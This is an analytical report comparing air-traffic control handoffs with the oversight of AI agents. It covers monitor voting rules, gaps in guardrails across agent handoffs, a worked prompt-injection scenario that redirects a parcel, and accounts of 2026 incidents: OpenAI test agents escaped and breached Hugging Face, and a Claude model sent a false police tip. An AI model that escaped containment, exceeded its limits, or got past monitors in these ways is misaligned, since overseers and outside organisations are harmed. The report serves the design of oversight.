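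A fixed order of precedence works because nobody has to discuss which instruction is right. At Überlingen, the collision came 36 seconds after the advisories, and the Tupolev's crew spent some of that time disagreeing about which one to follow. Each crew can also count on the other to follow the same rule, which matters because each manoeuvre is safe only if the other aircraft doesn't make the same one.

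A rule that always put the controller first would also settle the question, and might have prevented the collision at Überlingen. But TCAS usually has to act because a controller has missed something. If the controller then noticed late and gave an order, a crew already climbing on an advisory might have to reverse. TCAS also has more recent data, and it coordinates its advisories to the two aircraft.

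The rule has drawbacks. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so the overseer with precedence may have less information than the one it overrides. TCAS also issues some unnecessary orders. For example, it may order an aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude to level off because another aircraft is 1,000 feet above that altitude, even though the climbing aircraft would have stopped in time.

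*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, reports that 65 per cent of the advisories examined were orders to level off. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly them correctly.

### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They looked at 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess about 1,030 of them.

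Their stricter method checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. By that measure, pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories and did the opposite on 34 per cent. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, repeats the 34 per cent figure in its own warning about compliance, but the figure is misleading because the method can count a perfect response as an opposite one. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute who is told to level off has five seconds to react, and then needs about four more to stop the climb at the expected rate. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing, even if the pilot has done everything correctly.

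The other method allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By this method, 55 per cent of responses were compliant, 31 per cent were too weak and only 1 per cent were opposite. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends this method to its members and planned to add it to its safety dashboard in 2025.

The 55 per cent average hides a worse result. For orders to climb or descend, the kind that both crews received at Überlingen, the fairer method gives these figures:

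| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 85 | 31% |
| Too weak | 104 | 39% |
| None | 63 | 23% |
| Opposite | 9 | 3% |
| Excessive | 9 | 3% |

In the closest encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed an order to descend passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet when pilots didn't respond. These averages are only a rough guide because they come from five and nine cases, respectively.

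The radar study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply. *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA. Respondents had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. The Japan Airlines captain had also relied on what he could see. But sight can't be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes too, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

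These figures don't show how often pilots disobeyed an advisory because of a controller's order, but they do show that people don't always follow a clear rule. The system therefore needs a way to respond when they don't. In 2002, TCAS could already reverse an advisory in some situations, but it didn't at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL found that an improvement developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the 757's crew had followed it.

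### Three rules for AI monitors

An AI agent may have several monitors too, at different layers of the systems it uses. Suppose that five monitors check each action before the agent takes it. Each wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless actions and catches 80 per cent of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effects of each way of settling a disagreement.

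If any one monitor may stop the agent, a harmless action goes ahead only when all five pass it. The chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the monitors together stop 9.6 per cent of harmless actions. If a majority decides, at least three monitors have to make the same mistake at once:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

That is about one harmless action in 13,000. If one monitor has precedence, only its verdict takes effect and the others' are just recorded, so the error rates are the same as with a single monitor.

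| Rule | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| A majority decides | 0.008% | 94.2% |
| One has precedence | 2% | 80% |

Letting any monitor stop the agent is the safest rule if a stop causes little disruption. But harmful actions are usually rare, and if one action in 1,000 is harmful, this rule stops about 96 harmless actions for every harmful one. Staff who have to review them all may start approving them without looking. A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through almost 6 per cent of harmful actions. It also wastes specialist knowledge. If only one monitor can check a bank account number against a register, four others that have read only the agent's explanation shouldn't be able to outvote it.

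The table, in which precedence looks worst, covers only the choice between stopping and going ahead. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and if one overseer orders a climb and another orders a descent, a vote between them is a tie. When monitors give different orders, such as "finish the transfer" and "reverse it", someone must have decided beforehand which order takes precedence.

A company can combine the rules. TCAS overrides the controller only on vertical manoeuvres to avoid an imminent collision, and the controller directs the flight the rest of the time. Similarly, one AI monitor could have the final say on payments, while any of the five could stop the agent from deleting files.

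### When monitors share a base model

The arithmetic above depends on the monitors making independent mistakes. Five monitors built on the same base model are unlikely to do that, even with different instructions, because they learned from the same data and tend to misread the same things.

Suppose half of each monitor's mistakes come from the shared model, so all five make them together. All five raise a false alarm on the same 1 per cent of harmless actions and miss the same 10 per cent of harmful ones. Each monitor's remaining mistakes are independent, and its overall error rates are unchanged.

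| Rule | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| A majority decides | 1.0% | 89.0% |
| One has precedence | 2% | 80% |

The any-one rule used to miss about one harmful action in 3,000, and now it misses one in ten. The majority rule's false alarms have increased about 130-fold. The choice between the rules also changes, because letting any monitor stop the agent now catches only one percentage point more of the harmful actions than a majority vote does, but still stops about six times as many harmless ones. A company that tested each monitor separately wouldn't discover these changes, because each monitor still has a 2 per cent false-alarm rate.

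Recent research suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even without those links. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their capabilities increased, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself.

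Neither paper measured monitors deciding whether to stop an agent, so the 60 per cent figure can't go into the calculation above. But both give reason not to assume by default that monitors fail independently. A company could estimate how often its monitors fail together by running them all on the same set of actions already known to be harmless or harmful and counting the shared failures.

Buying monitors from different developers should help somewhat, but giving them different evidence may help more. For example, one monitor could read the agent's messages while an ordinary program compares the bank balance before and after a payment. TCAS gets much of its value from working separately from the controller's radar, but both rely on transponders for an aircraft's exact altitude, as the 2006 collision over Brazil showed.

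### When a stop does harm

Letting any monitor stop an agent also works only if stopping is safe. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent is moving its hinge contract to a cheaper supplier. It has to cancel the standing order with the old supplier before placing one with the new, and it cancels at 16:55 on a Friday. Before it can place the new order, a monitor flags the new supplier's unfamiliar bank account and stops the agent. The old supplier closes at 17:00. Nobody at the furniture maker reads the alert until Monday, when the factory is running out of hinges and has none on order.

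The monitor was right to question the account, and the stop would have done no harm five minutes earlier. In a single database, software can treat two steps as one transaction, so that an interruption undoes both, but it can't do that when one step is a cancellation at another company.

The furniture maker could therefore have all its monitors check the whole plan before the first step that the agent can't undo, and let any of them stop the agent then. After that step, one monitor would have precedence. It would have to choose between finishing the job and restoring the old order, because the agent, like an aircraft in flight, could no longer simply stop.

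Two monitors can also do harm by correcting the same mistake, especially if they belong to different companies. Suppose the agent pays an £8,000 invoice twice. The furniture maker's monitor orders the agent to recall the second payment through the bank. The supplier's monitor also detects the duplicate and orders the supplier's agent to refund £8,000. Either correction would have worked alone, as at Überlingen, but both go through and the supplier ends up with nothing for its hinges.

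The companies could agree in advance that the one that received the extra money refunds it while the other waits. The furniture maker would then depend on the supplier to act, so the agreement should set a deadline after which the furniture maker may recall the payment itself. The Karlsruhe controllers had no such exception when Zurich didn't answer. The agreement should also include a way to cancel any refund still on its way.

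## Who watches AI agents today, and what is lost between the watchers?

Four organisations can oversee an AI agent working on another company's website: the developer that runs the agent's model, the company that deploys the agent, the provider of a tool it uses, and the owner of the site. They rarely agree on how to divide the oversight, and each watches what passes through its own computers.

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent reaches the supplier's ordering platform through a web browser that a third company rents out. The table shows each overseer's usual position, though a contract or a product's design can change it.

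| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually isn't told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's reasoning, its tool calls and the text it receives | Requests to its model | Whether a tool call took effect, and whether a person checked it later |
| Deploying company (the furniture maker) | The agent's instructions, tool calls and results, and as much reasoning as the developer reveals | The agent, its tools and its permissions | What happens inside the supplier's systems |
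| Tool provider (the browser company) | The pages the agent opens and what it types | Calls to its own tool | What the furniture maker asked for, and what the agent does with other tools |
| Site owner (the supplier) | Incoming requests and the account behind them | Those requests and that account | The reason for a request, and often whether it came from a person or an agent |

In the hinge order, the model processed both the instruction to buy 4,000 hinges and the page selling them in boxes of ten, so the developer's computers handled the two facts that would have exposed the mistake. But a developer with thousands of customers has no reason to check their orders. The furniture maker could have found the same facts if it had kept the text of the pages its agent read.

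### What model developers monitor

Developers know less about their customers' agents than the table might suggest. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic can examine each tool call together with the conversation around it, but has no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session. It can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as its coding agent, Claude Code.

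Anthropic sampled nearly a million of its customers' tool calls, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. It treats such figures as upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none. But an agent that seems to work alone may have a person checking its output later, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered had really happened.

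A developer has much better access to the agents its own staff use, but it may still read only part of what they do. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's internal monitors covered all the output from reasoning models in common agent software and a quarter of the most consequential tool calls by common coding agents. The main monitor covered 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. A further stage filtered out false alarms, leaving about 50 cases a week for people to review.

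If the 0.2 per cent sample picks calls independently, the monitor has about an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 calls. One call can still reveal a good deal, because this monitor also receives the text sent to the model, which normally includes the agent's earlier steps. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

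Outsiders can't yet judge how well any of this works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about such monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often those cases pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which would mean little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

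### Does supervision travel with the task?

A company may deploy several agents that pass work to each other. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a task handoff lets a second agent take over the conversation. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the new agent sees the entire conversation history by default. A programmer can filter the history, for example to remove tool calls, or require the first agent to give a reason for the handoff in a set format. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an alternative in which the first agent calls the second as a tool and stays responsible for the final answer.

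So knowledge of the task carries over fairly well in a handoff, but the checks on the agents may not. The toolkit's automatic checks, called guardrails, can halt a run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. A tool guardrail runs whenever an agent uses the function it is attached to.

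Suppose the furniture maker uses a chain of three agents to answer customers. The first reads the customer's message and routes it. The second looks up the order and can change the delivery address. The third writes the reply and can issue refunds. The company's programmer gives every agent an input guardrail and an output guardrail, and puts a tool guardrail on the refund function.

| Agent | Input guardrail | Output guardrail | Tool guardrail |
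|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Runs | Doesn't run | None |
| Orders | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | None on the address function |
| Refunds | Doesn't run | Runs | Runs on the refund function |

A customer complains that a table is late. The message passes the routing agent's input guardrail, and the orders agent opens the courier's tracking page, where an attacker has planted instructions for agents to redirect the parcel. This is known as prompt injection. The orders agent changes the address, so the table is sent to the attacker, and neither of that agent's guardrails runs. The refunds agent then refunds a £30 delivery charge, which is within the limit, and writes a polite reply that passes the final check. The theft succeeds even though every guardrail that ran gave the correct result.

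A guardrail on the address function could have stopped this. OpenAI advises programmers to put checks next to the tool that performs the action, and a requirement for human approval still works after a handoff. These checks cover any agent that uses the tool, much as a sector controller handles any aircraft that enters the sector.

SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model* points out that tool guardrails don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the handoffs themselves. Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a guardrail halts it.

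Standing instructions can also get lost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Multi Agent* describes testing software in which a task handoff passes on the message history but removes system messages, which tell each agent its role and rules. The Institute sensibly removes them because instructions about one agent's tools could confuse another agent that lacks those tools. But if a rule such as "never refund more than £200" appears only in the first agent's system message, the second agent won't receive it.

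Claude Code has a different problem, in which a task can appear to gain authority when one agent hands it to another. In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's request would normally be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that anything the main agent had decided for itself would then look "fully authorized" to the monitor watching the subagent.

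Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the task before the main agent delegates it, while the monitor can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The monitor can refuse the delegation. It also checks each risky action the subagent proposes. When the subagent returns its work, the monitor reviews the subagent's whole history in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but by then the monitor can only attach a warning to the results.

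### What passes between companies

When the second agent belongs to another company, the two sides need a common way to communicate. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

The first agent reads a "card" describing what the second can do and how to reach it, then sends a message. Normally it gets back a task number. It can use this number to request cancellation or to follow the task through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" and "rejected". The first agent doesn't learn the second agent's tools, memory, model or plans. For a simple request, the second agent may reply without creating a task, which leaves no task number to look up later.

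The A2A specification makes this "opaque execution" a guiding principle. It lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, and many would probably refuse to take part otherwise. Air traffic controllers don't share all their plans either, but during a handoff both can see the aircraft on radar. If the furniture maker delegates a delivery to a haulier's agent, it has to rely on what that agent reports. The "rejected" state works like a controller's "unable", and "working" means the agent has started the task. Neither state shows whether anyone at the haulier is watching the agent.

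Tracing can supply some of the missing information. A trace is a record of steps that share an identifier, so an investigator can put them back together. The A2A project recommends, but doesn't require, that both sides pass on trace identifiers. A shared identifier makes it easier to match two companies' logs if the companies agree to show them to each other.

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition to the protocol that places the second agent's steps inside the first agent's trace, if both agents support it. The agent-building software tRPC-Agent-Go sends records of tool calls through the protocol's extension fields, and its developers plan to let users choose whether to share them. So a company that wants to see the steps of its partner's agent has to persuade the partner to turn such a feature on.

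OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, has a draft format for agents. The draft, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers steps such as creating an agent, calling one and using a tool, but still has the status "Development". TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* notes that the format has no field for a person's approval, and nothing to connect an approval with the action it authorised. The format also leaves out the content of messages by default, which protects privacy. As a result, an investigator might learn that the purchasing agent had contacted the supplier, but not what it had asked for.

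Published work on agents shows a similar imbalance between recording actions and being able to correct them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents to identify which controls each one clearly described.

| Control | Documents describing it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Rules for access to tools | 40 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 |
| Points where a person or policy can stop the agent | 6 |
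| Independent checking of results | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

These counts measure what authors wrote about, so companies may have controls they don't publish. Many research papers also have no reason to describe a complaints procedure. Still, Shi and DiFranzo identify a difficulty for people outside the deploying company, such as a passenger whose booking an agent cancels. The company may have a complete trace, while the passenger hasn't been told that an agent was involved and has no reference number to quote.

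### Free text and forms

Even when two agents work for the same company, one can misunderstand what the other passes on. Reid and colleagues trace much of this to handoffs in free text. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Sydney for a conference. The assistant summarises the request accurately for a booking agent but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

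A structured handoff uses a form with fixed fields. The booking agent would find the departure airport blank and ask for it. Software can check the form for missing entries before the next agent starts work, and the form is an obvious place for the company to attach logging. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical controls, and quote GitHub's engineers, who blame such failures on "missing structure, not model capability".

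Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination. Agents drifted off the task, withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, or acted against their own stated reasoning. The figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often these systems fail. An agent working alone could also act against its stated reasoning, so better handoffs wouldn't prevent the whole third.

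Later agents can't be relied on to repair the damage. Barrak, whom Reid and colleagues also cite, studied a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Passing on more text only partly solves the problem, because it can expose confidential information. Reid and colleagues report a study in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. A form limits what an agent can pass on and shows what is missing.

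But a complete form can still contain a mistake. The form on the supplier's ordering page accepted 4,000 as a valid quantity. A second field for the unit, "single hinges" or "boxes of ten", might have exposed the error, though no extra field would help if the agent filled it with something untrue.

Reid and colleagues describe such a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a name that suggested it existed. The other agents took the file as proof. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

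The agents passed on the invented list much as the controllers over Brazil passed on the Legacy's planned altitude. If they had used a form, they would have copied "93 contacts" onto it just as accurately. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that this one had no source.

### Records scattered over many agents

Task handoffs also make it harder to find out afterwards what happened. Reid and colleagues warn that when the reasons for a decision are spread across several agents' histories, no single log contains the whole chain. In the case of the redirected table, the routing agent's log shows an ordinary complaint and the refunds agent's log an ordinary refund. Only the orders agent's log shows the courier's page and the change of address. A reviewer who starts from the customer's next complaint has to know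 to look there.

A company that runs all three agents can combine their logs and give each agent its own identity so that a reviewer can tell them apart. Reid and colleagues also recommend that every handoff include a short, readable summary for the overseer, giving the objective, sender, receiver and task. To test whether reviewers can use these records, they suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed jobs and measuring their accuracy and how long they take. If the orders agent had belonged to the courier, the furniture maker would have had to ask the courier for the log it needed.

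### Do several watchers help?

The argument for overlapping overseers is that they can catch each other's mistakes, especially if they see different things. Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and hides web pages so that instructions planted in them can't reach it. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text. An attacker has to get past that program and then make the agent propose an action that looks acceptable to the monitor.

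Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a useful complement to monitoring its actions. It could reveal a harmful purpose behind actions that look innocent, while the action monitor could still catch a harmful act by an agent that hid its reasoning.

But a second watcher can also undo the first one's work. Claude Code's monitor has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first blocks.

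| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since users who are asked to approve every action accept 93 per cent of requests. But a company that wants a second watcher to reduce misses has to let it block actions that the first one allowed.

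People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Overlap can also lead each overseer to assume that another is watching, as both companies did with the hinge order. Current arrangements make this mistake easy. A developer can't see whether its customer has a person reviewing the agent's work. A customer may know that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an automatic reviewer and expect the same protection in an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit. OpenAI warns that such agents don't inherit the reviewer. These examples show how false assumptions could arise, but not how often they do.

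An overseer may also rely on a safeguard that somebody has switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters over eleven months. Anyone relying on the filters as one of several protections would have had one fewer than they thought.

Overlap is therefore safest when each overseer knows which others are active and what they cover. Anthropic moved in this direction after its models reached real systems from an outside evaluator's test environment in 2026. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment, and that its own monitoring of evaluations had mostly consisted of reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards to run a live monitor that is given the limits of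 each exercise. If the model exceeds them, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

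## What has happened when AI agents crossed into someone else's systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face detected the intruders about a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own agents. In the same month, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic didn't tell them for 81 days.

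Both were unannounced crossings, in which an agent enters another overseer's jurisdiction without anyone having offered or accepted it.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, some of the agents left their intended environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face and others. The dates below come mainly from the companies' statements and Reuters.

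| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage | Responders repair the damage, and tests resume on 7 July |
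| 8–9 July | Agents get out of the test environment | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It has told law enforcement, but doesn't know whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
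| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI | Responders start shutting the test down |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials | Both learn that they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI had three chances to see the problem before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders on 27 June worked out that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service. The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the messages or didn't grasp their significance. They dealt with a damaged service, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

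This part of the story does look like a failed handoff. All the people involved worked for one company, which could have required each team to brief the next. The Denver controllers left a similar gap when they went off shift without mentioning that Northwest 188 had never called them.

A better briefing might not have been enough, because the June responders knew about the messages and still advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists that decision among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

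Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early warnings and the days when the two companies found each other.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither these monitors nor the safeguards in OpenAI's products, such as the automatic reviewer in Codex, ran on these tests.

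OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, because a system that blocks hacking attempts would hide how well a model can hack. That is a good reason to remove blocks, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, which wouldn't change the model's score.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that its early July monitors would have caught the original.

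An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. On 27 June, people received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The volume of work probably made detection harder. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026).

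### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face's monitors caught the agents. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The agents were inside its systems from Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

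Hugging Face then had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and didn't know whose agents had produced them. When its staff tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

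Hugging Face called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the agents, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. In its public disclosure on 16 July, the company said only that it had informed law enforcement agencies and did not know which model was behind the attack. FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. That guess would have narrowed the search to a handful of companies.

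OpenAI, one of those companies and a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day, 17 July, to ask whether the breach had exposed any of its data. The two overseers could have explained the incident between them, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

OpenAI found the answer through an alert about something else. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

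Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found that the attacker took them. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside storage account. As with the order for 4,000 boxes of hinges, each side held part of the evidence, and neither could interpret it fully until they compared what they had.

Accounts of the dates differ in a few places:

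- **The escape.** Reuters' sources put the first attempt at around 9 July. OpenAI's later report has agents reaching the public internet on 8 July.
- **First contact.** OpenAI's report gives 17 July for its enquiry as a customer, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, working from a talk by OpenAI's own staff. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. They may not have known about the customer enquiry, or may not have counted it.
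- **The first warning signs.** Reuters reported in July that at least a week had passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. OpenAI's August report moved the first observation by its staff back to late May, nearly eight weeks before.

OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. OpenAI's report later confirmed the story's main point, that OpenAI recognised its agents' role only after Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion.

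Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, was also affected. It confirmed on 28 July that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers' assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI dates that intrusion to 9 July, two days before the one at Hugging Face. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that its models had used during the incident, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. If any of those owners had noticed the agents on 9 or 10 July and known whom to tell, OpenAI might have learned of them in time to protect Hugging Face.

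### The false tip in Philadelphia

The second set of incidents caused much less damage and took far longer to come to light. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

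On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page that asks the public for information about a killing.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip was sent, and most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent, which leaves less than three weeks between discovery and notification. The police called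 the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had marked the tip as spam, and it doesn't seem to have diverted any officers, so in a narrow sense the receiving side's check worked. But marking it as spam gave the police no reason to ask who had sent it, and didn't alert Anthropic. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they did thousands of strange things in a few days. By contrast, one false entry on a public form looks like any other, so only the agent's owner was likely to find out what had happened, by searching its own records.

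A search of this kind had already uncovered more serious cases. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised other organisations' real systems. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that the earliest dated from April, so it had gone unrecognised for at least nearly three months. A later, much larger search brought the total to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

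In those tests, a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the open internet when it was supposed to be offline. Anthropic didn't know the agent could reach outside systems, so it could hardly have warned anyone. The known cases come from companies that searched their records and published what they found, so they can't be used to estimate how many crossings have been missed because nobody looked.

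### Would a handoff procedure have helped?

In a failed handoff, two overseers have a procedure and it goes wrong. In 2015, when the Sofia controller saw an airliner that nobody had handed over, the controller could at least ask a neighbouring centre. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no warning, no way to attribute the activity to a company and no agreed contact to call.

McKerchar described the OpenAI incident as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and said that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Taken further, this view suggests that handoffs are irrelevant. An overseer can't offer to hand over an agent it doesn't know has escaped, and Hugging Face would have refused to take it anyway. Requiring visiting agents to identify themselves wouldn't have helped much either, because these agents were using other people's credentials.

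This argument seems right about the break-in itself. Stronger isolation or a working monitor could have prevented it, and no choice of wording in messages between the two companies would have. But OpenAI's containment depended partly on its staff passing on what they knew, and the people who repaired it on 5 July lacked information that their colleagues had.

The argument also has little bearing on what happened after 13 July. By then Hugging Face had stopped the agents on its own systems, but they were still running at OpenAI. Over the next six days they turned to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator control of a research cluster. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents and reach the right person at OpenAI on 13 July, or even 16 July, OpenAI would have benefited most, because it could have shut down the test days earlier.

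Containment fits the Philadelphia case less well, because the agent hadn't escaped from anywhere. Its task was to act on web pages chosen at random. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor probably wouldn't have flagged an agent filling in a form on a site it was supposed to visit.

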